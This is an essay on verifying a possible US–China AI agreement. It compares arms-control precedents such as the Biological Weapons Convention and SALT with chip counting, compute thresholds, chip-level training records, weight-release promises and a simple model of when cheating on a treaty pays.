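The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned these weapons but required no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

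By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have declared certain laboratories, accepted visits to some of them and allowed investigations when another member suspected a violation. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a state determined to cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of America's defences against biological attack.

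The first complaint had some basis. The same steel tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow a new one from a single vial. The second complaint was less convincing, because the chemical industry also has secrets, and the United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 with that industry's support. The convention allows inspections on short notice, but companies can cover equipment or keep inspectors out of some rooms if they show in another way that they are complying.

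Democracies, as well as autocracies, may refuse inspection. The Soviet record justified suspicion of autocracies that sign unverified promises, but a democracy ended these talks by rejecting the attempt to verify such promises.

### What inspectors could count in AI

| Agreement | What others could count or inspect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SALT | Silos and submarines | Warheads inside missiles |
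| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material at declared sites | Secret sites |
| Draft biological protocol of 2001 | Declared laboratories | Small cultures and the purpose of the work |
| A possible AI agreement | Data centres, chips and published weights | The purpose of a training run, better methods and secret copies |

Like nuclear weapons, frontier AI needs scarce equipment from a few suppliers. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 chip does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips for three months. With a tenth as many, the run would take two and a half years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

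Inspectors could set 32,000 chips as the amount whose disappearance they must notice, much as the IAEA does with 8 kilograms of plutonium. That standard would be demanding, because 32,000 chips are about 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity if the total equals 17.1 million H100s, as United Nations University reports. The middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000, enough for four 32,000-chip runs at once if they were all as fast as an H100. Inspectors would therefore have to start by finding out where the existing chips are.

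Satellites could help find the largest sites. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 32,000 H100s would use about 45 megawatts, and the power lines and cooling equipment for that are hard to hide. But an ordinary data centre that stores films and runs online shops can use as much power. Satellite images can show that the building exists, though someone has to go inside or get reliable records from the chips to learn what they are being used for.

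In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get such records. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots could have come from that run. They would also trace chips from the factory so that nobody could hide a large number of them. The inspectors would not have to read all of the developer's code, which might ease some of the concern about secrets that helped defeat the biological protocol.

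Both governments would have to trust the chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a way to track them or switch them off, which Nvidia denied. American officials would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device designed by Huawei. The two countries would probably have to design the device together, which could take years.

Even with perfect records of computing, a cap on it would share a weakness with SALT. Suppose both countries cap training runs at 10^26 operations, and better methods triple what developers get from each operation every year. After two years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 operations when the cap was set. The negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly or limit what models can do, as measured by common tests.

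Weights are harder still to control, because a thief can copy them onto a few disks and leave the original in place. Inspectors who find all of a country's plutonium in storage know that none has been stolen, but they can't tell whether a model's weights have been copied by finding them on the right server.

### How much agreement on values a deal needs

The precedents suggest that rivals need a common fear and a way to discover cheating in time. The second condition can be put roughly in numbers. Let v be what an agreement is worth to a government each month, g the extra benefit each month from cheating in secret, T the number of months the agreement would otherwise last, and d the months until the other side finds out and leaves. Cheating pays if

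g × d > v × (T − d)

Suppose secret cheating adds five times as much benefit per month as the agreement provides, and the agreement would last five years unless the cheating were discovered. If the cheating stays hidden for d months, a government gains the equivalent of 5d months of the agreement's benefits and loses the remaining 60 − d months. Cheating therefore benefits the government only if 5d > 60 − d, which means it must stay hidden for more than ten months. Better inspection shortens d and gives a government more reason to comply, whatever its views on elections.

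Political values still affect v, the value a government places on the agreement. A government that cares little about an epidemic abroad gets less from an agreement that prevents one, and will cheat sooner. But one that fears for its own hospitals or survival may value the agreement as highly as any democracy does. The two sides don't need the same v, as long as both are high enough to keep them from cheating.

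The calculation fails if cheating could bring a permanent advantage. A Soviet leader who hid 20 extra missiles in 1975 would still have faced thousands of American warheads. If Amodei is right that a country with much better AI could dominate all others, one hidden training run might be worth more than decades of cooperation, and ten months would be far too long to take to discover it. His argument for an American lead therefore also supports very good verification, because countries can gain more by cheating when the technology is more decisive.

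These conditions rule out some agreements for now. Neither side could check a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, since the same drone can fly with or without an officer's approval, and a software update can change whether it needs that approval overnight. A secret limit on training would be only slightly easier to check until inspectors have counted the chips.

A promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models would be much easier to verify. Any breach would be public, so testers in both countries could download the model and check whether it exceeds the agreed limit. They would need a common test, such as the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, but no access to each other's laboratories. A government could still arrange a leak and blame thieves, but few organisations can train such a model, so there would be few suspects.

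Neither side could undo a release after discovering it, so the promise would work only if each side valued the other's continued restraint. China's draft export controls would give its government the legal power to keep such a promise, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before the US government could make the same promise.
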